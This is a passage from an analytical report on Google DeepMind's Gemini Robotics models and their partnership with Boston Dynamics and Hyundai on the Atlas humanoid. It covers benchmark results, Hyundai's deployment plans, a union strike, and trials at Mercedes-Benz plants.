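To measure the value of a specialised planner, DeepMind tested the system on eight long jobs, including packing a suitcase, choosing food for someone with a nut allergy and putting blocks away in a drawer. It compared the VLA alone, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner, and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner. It scored each setup on progress, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The VLA alone scored no more than 44%. With the ER model it often scored close to 80%, and on the more complex jobs it scored nearly twice as much as with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also counted where the two systems with planners went wrong.

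| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA could not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| All failures | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for most of the improvement. The VLA was the same in both systems, yet it also failed less often, perhaps because the ER model gave it clearer or easier instructions. Even the better system failed 22% of the time. The tests used only ALOHA and the Franka arms, not a humanoid, which could lose its balance or walk to the wrong place halfway through a job.

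### Moving skills between robots

Version 1.5 was also DeepMind's first VLA to control ALOHA, the Franka arms and Apollo without a separate copy of the model for each. The three robots have different joints, cameras and hands, so a recording of one robot's movements can't be used directly to control another. DeepMind calls its solution motion transfer and describes it in general terms as a network design and training method that aligns the data from different robots and finds what they have in common. For example, putting a cup on a shelf has the same effect on the cup whichever robot does it.

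The researchers tested this by giving each robot tasks for which they had collected data only on a different robot. They compared models trained on one robot's data, on data from all three, and on data from all three with motion transfer. A model trained on one robot's data did poorly, while the model with motion transfer completed some of the tasks. The earlier Open X-Embodiment work had shown that shared data could improve a robot's performance, but there had been few demonstrations of a skill passing directly from one type of robot to another.

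The benefit depended on how much data each robot already had. ALOHA had plenty, and the other robots' recordings helped it mainly when the researchers used motion transfer. The Franka arms had a moderate amount and gained from both the recordings and motion transfer. Apollo had the least data and gained the most from the other robots' recordings, but motion transfer added little. DeepMind suggests that the method may work less well when the robots' bodies are very different. This limit matters for work on Atlas, because a walking robot is very different from a two-armed table.

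In a wider comparison, version 1.5 did better than both the first Gemini Robotics and Gemini Robotics On-Device, a smaller VLA that DeepMind released in June 2025 to run on the robot itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports the new model's progress scores, out of 1, as 0.83 on familiar tasks, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with unfamiliar wording and 0.70 on new tasks in new surroundings. Its lowest score was 0.54, when it had to adapt its movements to new positions or objects. More varied robot data might close that gap, but more text and pictures are unlikely to, because the web has many examples of different wording and lighting but almost nothing about how hard to press on a lid.

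DeepMind acknowledges that the comparison with On-Device was uneven, because the older model had learned from less data and needed a separate copy for each robot. It was more careful about test conditions, running the competing models in turn on the same robot so that a loose cable or a change of light would affect all of them. For day-to-day development, DeepMind ran over 90% of its test episodes in simulation and used real robots for the final judgement. This worked because the simulator ranked the models in much the same order as the real robots did.

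### Whole bodies in versions 2 and 2.5

Until 2026, DeepMind's VLAs had controlled only the upper body of a humanoid, for work at a table. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, was the first to control the legs as well. In Parada's main example, someone asked Apollo 2, Apptronik's newer humanoid, to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. The model could also control a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom well enough to tie a knot. Parada acknowledged that DeepMind's robots still needed to move faster.

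*CLIFT* (2026) shows one way to connect a VLA to a walking robot. It describes an experiment with a related model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, on the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The VLA takes in images from two head cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. It gives exact targets for the arms and hands, but for the legs it gives only a speed along the floor and a direction to face. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, turns these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. Each chunk of VLA output covers 1.6 seconds, and the robot finishes one chunk before it gets the next.

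With this design the VLA can be slow, because it never has to react when the robot stumbles. The disadvantage is that it can only send commands the controller accepts. If its commands for the lower body are limited to a speed and a direction, it cannot make the robot brace a knee against a crate. Boston Dynamics' earlier network for Atlas sent targets for the feet and torso as well as the hands, which gave it more freedom but also more to learn. DeepMind and Boston Dynamics have not published how they will divide control of Atlas between a Gemini model and Boston Dynamics' own controller, and working out that division may be one of the harder parts of the project.

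DeepMind updated the ER model in April 2026. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) gave reading the needle of a pressure gauge as an example of the reasoning a robot needs in a factory. ER 2, released in July, builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. ER 2 accepts text, images, video and sound but produces only text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026), so it still needs a VLA or other software to move anything. It can plan jobs that last several minutes and divide the work between different machines. In one demonstration, it had Apollo 2 work with a pair of Franka arms.

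The third model released in July, On-Device 2, avoids the delay of contacting a remote data centre and keeps working if the connection fails. DeepMind based it on Gemma, Google's family of smaller models. Parada wrote that engineers could adapt it to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. She named Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen robots, which had very different shapes and sensors. Her claim covers two-armed robots and does not show that 200 examples would be enough to teach the model to control Atlas's whole body.

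DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable VLA and emphasized dexterity, reliability and safety. The release keeps the division between a VLA and an ER model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* says it can control robots from tabletop arms to full humanoids, and that it adjusts a humanoid's centre of gravity as the robot steps, squats or bends. The VLA itself may keep the robot balanced, but given the delays involved, it seems more likely that the VLA chooses a suitable posture and a faster controller handles the balancing.

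### Why not in 2015?

The lower half of this arrangement already existed when Google owned Boston Dynamics. MIT's controller could keep Atlas balanced while it followed a chosen path. But nobody had a network that could take a camera image and a sentence and decide where the hands and feet should go. By 2015, image networks could name the objects in a photograph, and DeepMind had a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen. Neither could work out how a robot should move its arms to carry out an unfamiliar request in an unfamiliar room.

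Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design on which Gemini and its predecessors depend, in June 2017, the same month SoftBank agreed to buy Boston Dynamics. Vision-language models with the broad knowledge that RT-2 used came several years later. Google could not have obtained this technology in 2015 by buying companies or hiring researchers, because nobody had yet done the necessary research.

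Training data would have been another obstacle. Levine's arms could practise for weeks because they were fixed in place and could not fall over. The hydraulic Atlas was heavy, could fall and existed in small numbers. An operator could have recorded some demonstrations on it, but recording thousands of hours would have required constant repairs. The fast, cheap simulated training that now teaches Atlas to balance was also at an early stage.

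A very patient owner might have started recording demonstrations anyway, since they stay useful for a while. Google trained RT-2 on recordings it had made for RT-1. But Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas in 2024, and its successor has different joints and a different range of movement. Using the old recordings to train the new robot would have required something like motion transfer, and DeepMind's results suggest that this method is weakest when robots differ a lot.

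Brin was therefore right that the technology was not ready, at least for a general-purpose Atlas, whether or not that was why Alphabet sold the company. Alphabet would have had to wait about seven years for RT-1 and about ten for Gemini Robotics. Boston Dynamics could still have sold Spot in the meantime, because an inspection robot can follow a planned route without understanding open-ended instructions.

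### What DeepMind gains from Atlas

The most obvious gain is data. Recordings of Atlas at work could be valuable to a model that has to sort parts, while demonstrations of dancing and acrobatics are of little use to it.

*Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up*, a newsletter summary of a Wired report, says that data from Boston Dynamics' robots will help improve the Gemini models' performance in the real world. In 2025, DeepMind had less data from humanoids than from its other robots, and motion transfer did little to make up for the shortage. The direct remedy is to record more data from humanoids at work.

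Atlas can also provide training data that a tabletop robot cannot. It can lift 50 kg, more than half the weight of the electric prototype. That load changes how the robot must stand, how fast it can turn and where it can safely put its feet. A model trained mainly on data from arms bolted to a table has little chance to learn about these effects.

A capable robot also makes experiments easier to interpret. When a weak or unsteady machine drops a box, researchers may not know whether the model chose a bad movement or the robot failed to carry out a good one. Atlas has strong motors and a controller developed over decades, so more of the remaining failures should come from the model. This is an inference, since the partners have not published results from Gemini on Atlas.

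DeepMind also needs variety because its larger aim is an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot", as Parada described it in The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Atlas is a demanding test of that idea because its joints turn all the way round. Someone steering it with a headset will tend to move as people do, and may never demonstrate the quickest way for Atlas to reach something behind it.

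DeepMind could also make these gains with other robots. It already had Apptronik's Apollo, which it used for its main whole-body demonstration in July 2026, although Parada thanked Boston Dynamics as a partner in the same post. Atlas's hands have three digits, while the hand that tied the knot has five fingers, so finger skills may not transfer easily between them. For delicate handwork, DeepMind could probably collect data more cheaply on fixed arms. Atlas is most useful for work that combines handling objects with strength and balance, such as carrying heavy parts around a factory.

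## The business explanation: Hyundai as buyer, Google as supplier

The other explanation of the 2026 partnership is about money. On this view, Google came back to Atlas because it could now work on the robot without the burdens that had made it sell, however good its models were. The argument goes like this:

1. Hyundai pays Boston Dynamics' losses, so Google doesn't have to.
2. Hyundai will build Atlas and use most of the first robots in its own plants, so Google doesn't have to find a product or a customer.
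3. Google supplies AI models to several robot makers and owns none of them, so it doesn't depend on any one robot.
4. Google can therefore work on Atlas for little more than the cost of the research.

The first premise is well documented, since Boston Dynamics still loses money and its new investment comes from Hyundai's companies and chair. DeepMind has to pay for researchers and computing, but Hyundai will pay most of the cost if Atlas turns out to be another of the ten-year projects that Rosenberg objected to.

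The other two premises are weaker, because most of Hyundai's plans are for 2028 or later and Google owns part of a company that competes with Boston Dynamics.

### Hyundai's plan for 25,000 robots

Hyundai Motor Group published its robotics strategy on the day Boston Dynamics announced the DeepMind partnership. Atlas is to start work in 2028 at the group's car plant near Savannah, Georgia, where it will put parts in order for the assembly line. Hyundai plans to have it assembling components by 2030 and doing heavier work after that, with safety and quality checks at each stage. The group also promised a US factory able to make 30,000 robots a year, as part of a plan to invest $26 billion in the country over four years from 2025.

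Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) placed that factory in Georgia, but the choice may not have been final. In May, the Miami Herald described Georgia as the leading candidate, ahead of Massachusetts, because new robots could be tested immediately at the car plant.

At a meeting in Boston on 18 May 2026, Hyundai told investors how many robots it wants for its own use. Slides from Hyundai Motor Group (2026) list "25,000+ Units of Captive Demand", or demand from within the group, at Hyundai and Kia plants. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*, the group aims to secure these orders before selling to outsiders, which removes the uncertainty of entering a new market. The Investor reported that Kia's chief executive had named Kia's Georgia plant as the second site.

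The group will make the most expensive parts too. Its parts maker, Hyundai Mobis, agreed in January to supply the actuators for Atlas, as Boston Dynamics (2026) announced. Actuators account for about 60% of the robot's material costs, according to The Investor.

| Planned date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Atlas starts sequencing parts at Hyundai's Georgia plant | Hyundai Motor Group |
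| 2028 | Robot factory opens, with capacity for 30,000 a year | Hyundai Motor Group |
| 2028 | Mobis actuator plant opens, with capacity for 350,000 a year | Hyundai Motor Group |
| Second half of 2029 | Atlas starts work at Kia's Georgia plant | The Asia Business Daily |
| 2030 | Atlas starts assembling components | Hyundai Motor Group |

In May, Boston Dynamics was making only four Atlas robots a month, according to a Semafor report that Pearl cites, far short of the 2,500 a month needed to make 30,000 a year. Hyundai's chair has also given a later date for reaching that rate. In April he expected it by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung*. Both dates could be right if the factory opens in 2028 and takes two years to reach full production, but Hyundai has not explained the difference.

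The actuator figures are also hard to reconcile. A plant that makes 350,000 actuators a year could supply 30,000 robots with fewer than 12 each. That fits the industry estimate of "more than 10" per robot in The Investor, but Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom and would ordinarily need a motor for nearly every one. Perhaps the estimate counts only the largest actuators, and the small ones in the hands come from elsewhere. Otherwise the plant could supply actuators for well under 30,000 robots a year.

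Hyundai's own orders, 25,000 robots, would keep the factory busy for only ten months at full capacity. The 25,000 appears to be a total for several years, although The Investor compares it with a single year's output and gets 83%. Industry estimates put the cost of an early production Atlas at $130,000 to $140,000, falling to about $30,000 once the company has built more than 50,000. Hyundai's demand covers only half of that number. To reach the lower cost, Boston Dynamics would need outside customers, or Hyundai would have to buy far more robots than it has announced.

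Early sales to Hyundai will also be poor evidence of what Atlas is worth, because the group can set the prices its companies charge each other. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 similarly argues that orders from inside the group cannot show whether the business works unless customers outside it also keep paying.

Still, when Google owned Boston Dynamics, nobody was offering to put thousands of walking robots to work. Even if Hyundai buys only a tenth of the robots it has announced, Atlas will have a first customer with real jobs for it, without Google having to find one.

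### The union's response

Hyundai Motor's South Korean union objected to the plan within three weeks. In an internal letter, it warned of "employment shocks" and told members that no robot using new technology would enter the workplace unless the union and management agreed, according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), a Reuters report. The union believed the plan was meant to cut labour costs, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). Hyundai instead describes robots doing dangerous and repetitive work while people train and supervise them.

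In June more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted for a strike. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the union wanted to use the threat of a strike to win job protection against Atlas. Partial strikes began in July. According to an account in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* (2026), this was the first time a dispute over humanoid robots had stopped work at a car plant.

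Hyundai rejected that description. The company said that the union's current demands concerned pay and working conditions, and that the first robots would go only to the American plant (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). But the union's demands included job protection against AI and automation, along with higher bonuses and a later retirement age (AsiaOne, 2026, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*). The robots were one of several causes of the strike, so each side was describing part of it.

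Hyundai and the union reached a deal on 25 August, four days after the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Hyundai agreed to keep the union informed about new technology, to discuss employment when it introduces new businesses, and to hire 500 technical workers for its Korean production lines, according to AsiaOne and The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026). Neither report mentions the veto the union had claimed in January. The deal won 61.55% of the vote. The union calculated that its strikes had reduced Hyundai's output by about 55,200 vehicles, according to The Korea Times (2026).

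The union can't easily stop Hyundai from using Atlas in Georgia, but it may decide whether Hyundai ever needs 25,000 robots. The Georgia plant has about 1,700 workers and more than 1,000 robots already, according to the Miami Herald, so it could use only a small share of the 25,000. Kia's Georgia plant could use some more. Most of the rest would presumably have to go to plants elsewhere, including the large ones in South Korea where the union's members work. Hyundai has not published a breakdown by country.

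The dispute supports the business explanation in one respect. In 2016 Google's publicists worried that people saw Atlas as a threat to their jobs. Ten years later, workers went on strike against Hyundai, partly for that reason. Google now leaves most of the public argument about factory jobs to Hyundai, which owns the factories.

### Google's other robot makers

Google had acted as a supplier to another robot maker before its work on Atlas. Apptronik announced its partnership with DeepMind in December 2024 (RoboticsTomorrow, *Apptronik Partners with Google DeepMind Robotics*). On 24 March 2026, the German company Agile Robots announced a research partnership to put the Gemini Robotics models on its industrial robots (Agile Robots, 2026). Like Boston Dynamics, it had started as one of DeepMind's four testers in 2025. Other firms can join a waiting list to test the models, according to Google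 DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has compared this plan with Android, the Google software that runs on many companies' phones. According to The Decoder, he told Wired that he saw Gemini as a similar layer for robots. He wants other companies to make the hardware. Google's earlier robotics work also had a link to Android, whose co-founder, Andy Rubin, bought the robot companies for Google.

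The analogy with Android is imperfect because robots differ in their joints, hands and sensors, while most phones have much the same parts. Google also makes money from the searches and app sales that Android brings, but it has not explained how it would make money from robots. It could charge for each use of a model in its data centres. Hyundai plans to rent out robots by subscription, as it already does for customers such as DHL and Nestlé, and part of the monthly fee could go to the AI supplier. That is speculation, since neither company has described such an arrangement.

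Google owns part of Apptronik, so it is not quite true that it owns none of its robot makers. It was among the existing investors that led Apptronik's $520 million funding round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026). This was five weeks after DeepMind announced its work with Boston Dynamics, whose Atlas competes with Apptronik's Apollo for factory jobs. The conclusion still holds because Google does not control any of these companies or have to cover all of their losses, but it now has a financial interest in Apptronik's success that it lacks in Boston Dynamics'.

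DeepMind also hired a hardware specialist, Aaron Saunders, from Boston Dynamics in November 2025. Semafor's *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025) presents the hire as part of a wider push into robotics. Even a company that supplies only software could use his expertise, because DeepMind's models have to work on machines that other people designed, and somebody has to judge which machines are worth the effort and what their motors and sensors can do. The hire could also be a first step towards a Google robot, which would undermine the supplier explanation, but DeepMind has not announced one.

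There is no public evidence that Saunders arranged the Atlas agreement, although the companies announced it about six weeks after the news that he had joined DeepMind. The agreement gave DeepMind a fleet of robots from Boston Dynamics' limited output for 2026, so talks had probably begun before he arrived. He may well have made it easier for the two teams to work together.

### Rivals and investors

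Both companies were under pressure from a boom in humanoid robots. Bloomberg reported that Apptronik's valuation had roughly tripled in a year, to more than $5.5 billion. The reported price of SoftBank's last shares in Boston Dynamics implied a valuation of only $3.4 billion to $3.9 billion. Agility, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 after a merger that valued it at $2.5 billion. SoftBank's second Vision Fund was among Agility's backers while SoftBank was selling its shares in Boston Dynamics.

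Other companies had also reached factories first. The Figure 02 robot, made by the American start-up Figure, handled more than 90,000 parts during a ten-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, according to 虎嗅网. It also argues that the Chinese company Unitree is closing the gap in fast, agile movement, which had been Boston Dynamics' clearest advantage. Elon Musk has talked of building a million of Tesla's Optimus humanoids a year at one Californian factory. Pearl calls Tesla's claims outlandish, but investors may still judge Hyundai against them.

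Boston Dynamics probably concluded that athletic movement would no longer set Atlas apart and that it needed better AI quickly. Tesla and Figure develop the AI for their own humanoids, and if companies like them win most of the market, few robot makers will be left to use Google's models. Supplying a well-known independent robot could help Google prevent that. Neither company has given competition as its reason for the partnership, so this is an inference from their positions.

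### What the partners have not disclosed

Nobody outside the companies knows who pays whom. Google may be buying its Atlas robots, Boston Dynamics may be paying for the models, or each side may be covering its own costs, as is common in joint research. Even if Google is buying the robots, they would be a small expense for it. At the industry's estimate of $140,000 each, twenty would cost $2.8 million, though those built in 2026 probably cost more. DeepMind is likely to spend far more than that on computing and salaries.

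The data may be worth more than any payment. Hyundai's training centre in Georgia, which opened in September 2026, is meant to accumulate "millions of hours" of data, according to the company's slides. Boston Dynamics told investors that it was the only company already collecting robot data at hundreds of customer sites. DeepMind needs such data, but neither company has disclosed whether DeepMind may keep what it learns from Atlas or use it to train models for other robots.

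The agreement with Agile Robots is clearer on this point. Automation World's *Google DeepMind and Agile Robotics Combine Robotics Platforms* (2026) reports that the partnership will focus on capturing data from working robots to improve DeepMind's models. If the Atlas agreement works the same way, data from Hyundai's factories could help train Apollo, a competitor in which Google has invested. Hyundai would have good reason to forbid that, but a ban would make the partnership much less valuable to DeepMind, so this may have been one of the harder points to negotiate.

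Google has evidently not promised to work only with Boston Dynamics, since it announced a partnership with Agile Robots eleven weeks later. It is unknown whether Boston Dynamics may use another company's models for the same work, or how long the agreement lasts. If the agreement ends before 2028, Google could finish its research and leave before Atlas does any regular factory work, with no part in the product.

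Hyundai has given one clue to how the companies divide the work. An investor slide from May describes "Two AI 'Brains'" for Atlas, with a "reasoning AI layer" from Google DeepMind and a "physical AI layer" from Boston Dynamics. In January, Boston Dynamics had said it needed help with vision-language-action models. Google's role on the slide seems smaller than that, and closer to planning than to motor control. But investor slides simplify, and the two companies could still be developing an action model together. If the division is real, it favours Boston Dynamics, because a planner that passes on instructions in words is easier to replace than a network trained on Atlas's own movements.

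### Why not in 2021?

The business explanation does not easily explain why the partnership began only in 2026. Hyundai, which already owned car plants, took control of Boston Dynamics in June 2021 and has covered most of its losses since then. Google had been free of the losses since it sold the company to SoftBank in 2017. If the losses were all that had kept Google away from Atlas, it could have proposed joint research at any time after the sale, and there is no sign that it did.

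Two business conditions changed after 2021. Boston Dynamics had no plan to sell a humanoid until 2024, so Hyundai could not have been a customer for one before then. Google's researchers could train models on Alphabet's own robots until Alphabet closed Everyday Robots in February 2023, so they had less need for other companies' robots before the closure. The closure probably pushed Google towards partnerships, and its partnership with Apptronik followed 22 months later.

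But both changes depended partly on technology. Boston Dynamics credited advances in AI for its decision to sell a humanoid. Google had little to supply in 2021, before it had RT-1 or Gemini Robotics. That year, DeepMind's head of robotics said the field was ten years behind the rest of AI, according to Semafor.

The technical explanation accounts for the partnership's timing better than the business explanation does. Better models explain why Google wanted capable humanoids to work with by 2025, but not why it chose a partnership when it could have bought another robot maker or rebuilt Everyday Robots. Business conditions explain that choice better. Alphabet had twice paid for robot companies and then given them up, and by 2026 it could use a robot without buying the whole company.

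### Could Boston Dynamics do without Google?

Rohit Prasad worked on Amazon's Nova models, so he knows how to build the kind of large model that Google supplies. He did not make the agreement with Google, and he could decide that Boston Dynamics should have its own model.

Boston Dynamics had revenue of $112 million in 2025, so building its own equivalent of Gemini would make little sense. Training such a model takes huge amounts of computing and text, most of which has nothing to do with robots. Hyundai could afford to try, as it plans to invest 125.2 trillion won (about $93 billion) in South Korea over five years, with robotics and AI among its priorities. But it would spend heavily to copy something that several companies already sell.

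Boston Dynamics could more easily build only the part that moves the robot and buy the planning from whichever laboratory offered the best terms. For the part it built, it could start from an openly available vision-language model and train it on recordings of Atlas. It could also draw on its work with the Toyota Research Institute and on the training system for Atlas that it shares with the Robotics and AI Institute, which Boston Dynamics (2025) announced in February 2025. Hyundai also has a partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA for computing and simulation software. This arrangement would fit the division of work on Hyundai's slide, with another supplier in Google's place.

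It would lose DeepMind's experience of training one model on many kinds of robot. It would probably also lose some time, which matters if Atlas is to start work in 2028. Prasad has not announced any change to the partnership. His background may make him a tougher customer for Google without making him a competitor, since he can judge what the models are worth and what replacing them would cost.

Google could also manage without Boston Dynamics, because it has Apollo for humanoid research and Agile Robots for industrial data. Nothing the companies have made public commits either of them to staying in the partnership. That suits Google, which can leave without having to find a buyer, but Hyundai cannot count on Google's help for as long as Atlas may need it.

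## Evidence from 2026 on readiness for factory work

How much Hyundai would lose if Google left depends on how well the Gemini models can do factory work. Their ability also bears on the two explanations of the partnership. If better AI brought the companies together, the new models should let a humanoid do jobs that nobody could program at a reasonable cost in 2016, whereas if the business arrangement mattered more, the partnership would have made sense even with models that were years from being useful. DeepMind published test results in July and November 2026 that help show what the models can do, but the humanoid in the tests was Apptronik's Apollo 2, not a Boston Dynamics robot.

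### Gemini Robotics 2 on Apollo 2

DeepMind gave success rates for eleven kinds of task when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and Alicia Kirana Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2: what DeepMind's own numbers show* (2026) both copied the figures from DeepMind's charts and agree on all eleven. The same trained model controlled every robot in the table.

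| Robot and hands | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
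| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka arms, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka arms, two-fingered grippers | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka arms, two-fingered grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The score for the floor is the most worrying for a factory humanoid. To reach the floor, a robot has to crouch and shift its weight while guiding its hands, and Apollo 2 failed more than half the time. This kind of movement would also justify buying a humanoid, because a pair of arms on a stand can already work at table height. Atlas might do better with the same model, since some of the failures may come from Apollo's physical limits.

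The bulb results come from the same hand on the same robot. Utomo attributes the difference to the motion, because a loose grip is enough to unscrew a bulb, but to screw one in, the hand has to keep the thread aligned while it turns. Many assembly jobs in a car plant, such as starting a bolt or pushing a connector fully into place, have the same difficulty.

The grippers averaged 81% and the five-fingered SharpaWave hands 49%. Humanoid Guide describes a widening gap between reliable work with grippers and unreliable work with humanlike hands. The comparison is uneven because the grippers were tested on different tasks and mounted on arms that cannot fall over. On simple picking, where the tasks were most alike, Apollo's Inspire hands did about as well as the grippers when picking from a shelf or table. The hands did worse on tasks that would also be hard for a gripper, such as tying a rubbish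 bag, which DeepMind's charts do not show a gripper attempting.

Neither account gives the number of trials. The five SharpaWave scores are all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If there were 25, the 36% for screwing in a bulb means nine successes, and the true rate could be from about 20% to 55%. The order of the four weakest tasks would then mean little, but the difference between 36% and 92% is far too large to be luck.

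DeepMind published its weak results and wrote in a chart caption that multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging". Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, concluded from the company's own figures that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks. Utomo looked for similar figures and found that Figure, Tesla and Unitree had published no success rates for their latest robot models. Buyers therefore cannot tell whether these rivals' models fail less often than DeepMind's.

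*TAO-DA* (2026) provides outside results to compare with the gripper scores. The researchers tested several VLAs on the G1, a two-armed humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot. They trained each model further on the same 9,080 recordings and usually ran 20 trials per condition. On the one-armed tasks, their own model succeeded 88.4% of the time, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 82% and π0.5, a newer version of the π0 that DeepMind had tested in 2025, 80.5%. The tasks were different from DeepMind's, so the two sets of scores can't be used to rank the models against each other. But models from several suppliers scored in the same range on simple handling, so Google is unlikely to be the only company that could provide this part of Atlas's software.

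DeepMind also tested ER 2, the planning model, by having either a VLA or a person carry out its instructions on a real robot. According to Utomo, it scored 60% with the VLA and 74% with a person steering the robot remotely. A person can recover from a bad grasp or work out what a vague instruction meant, so the 14-point difference is a rough measure of what the VLA lacked. Even with a person at the controls, the system fell 26 points short of a perfect score, and much of that shortfall probably came from the planner, so a better VLA alone would not have made the system ready for a factory.

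### Version 2.5 and the Mercedes-Benz trials

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed less than 15 weeks later, on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so a success rate that rose by 100% doubled but could still be low.

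Some individual tasks improved by much more, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Take a hanging mug down and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
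| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

In July, DeepMind reported 32% for a dustpan task, but the November baseline for brushing rubbish into a dustpan is 0%. The later test may have been harder or used a different robot, or DeepMind may have compared the new model with something other than the July release. The July and November scores therefore cannot be combined to measure progress. Companies also tend to pick their largest improvements for a launch, so the seven tasks are probably not typical of the 200.

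Google DeepMind's product page for version 2.5 advertises "human-level dexterity". In July, Parada described that as a goal, and the new scores do not show that DeepMind has since reached it. The model succeeded in 40% of its attempts to fold a pair of trousers, a lower rate than most adults would achieve.

The factory results came from two Mercedes-Benz plants, at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. On working production lines, Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into trays in the order the line needed them. As the planner, ER 2 tracked the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Apollo 2 worked on its own and succeeded 96% of the time.

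According to 凤凰网科技, DeepMind called the work a proof of concept and did not disclose how long it lasted, how many trials the robot made or how fast the line was moving. The published accounts also give no figure for how often a person had to step in. The number of trials matters because it affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot failed once in 25 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 80% to 99%. With the same failure rate over 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

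It is also unclear what DeepMind counted as one success. The robot misplaced 4% of brackets if DeepMind counted them singly, but only about 0.8% if it counted complete trays of, say, five. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) both covered the trials by reporting on DeepMind's release, so they do not independently confirm the score.

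Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved the model's performance, and that it got only slightly worse on the real line, 智东西 reports. He has a commercial interest in the claim, and "slightly" is imprecise. A small drop would still be notable, because moving from a laboratory to a factory changes the lighting, the bins and the wear on the parts, which often spoils good test results.

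These trials are the best evidence from 2026 for the technical explanation. The job closely resembles the one Hyundai has chosen for Atlas, and a few weeks of training is much less work than programming the robot for every part. The trials are weaker evidence that the job needs a humanoid. Factories can already buy fixed arms with cameras that pick loose metal parts out of bins, and the published accounts do not mention Apollo 2 walking. Utomo describes Apollo 2 as a machine for collecting data and says the commercial model will be Apollo 3, which has no announced date.

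### Atlas and Spot

By 5 December 2026, neither company had published a measured result for a Gemini model controlling Atlas. DeepMind obtained its scores for whole-body work and its factory score using Apollo 2.

The lack of a strong early result on Atlas may only reflect how little time the companies have had. The research was due to start in early 2026, and an unfamiliar robot needs new recordings and a new connection between the model and the balance controller. Boston Dynamics also seldom publishes success rates, and gave none for the network it trained with Toyota's institute. DeepMind has made version 2.5 available to its robot-making partners, so Boston Dynamics can probably test it. But a strong result would have helped Boston Dynamics impress investors and DeepMind promote its models, so the lack of one is mild evidence that the work on Atlas is not far along.

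DeepMind has shown a Gemini model working with a Boston Dynamics robot, but the robot was Spot, which fetched popcorn in a demonstration from the July release. According to Utomo, the system sent its commands through Spot's programming interface. Such an interface lets outside software command the robot to walk somewhere or pick something up, and Boston Dynamics' own controllers then work out the steps and joint movements. The Gemini system therefore chose the actions and their order, much as SayCan had chosen among stored skills in 2022.

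The demonstration is useful evidence about planning. A customer who could tell Spot to check the gauges on the second floor would save some programming. In DeepMind's tests, ER 2 read instruments correctly 65.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% for version 1.6, so an inspector would still want to check the images. The popcorn errand was done by a four-legged robot, so it leaves open whether a Gemini model can control the body of a humanoid as complex as Atlas.

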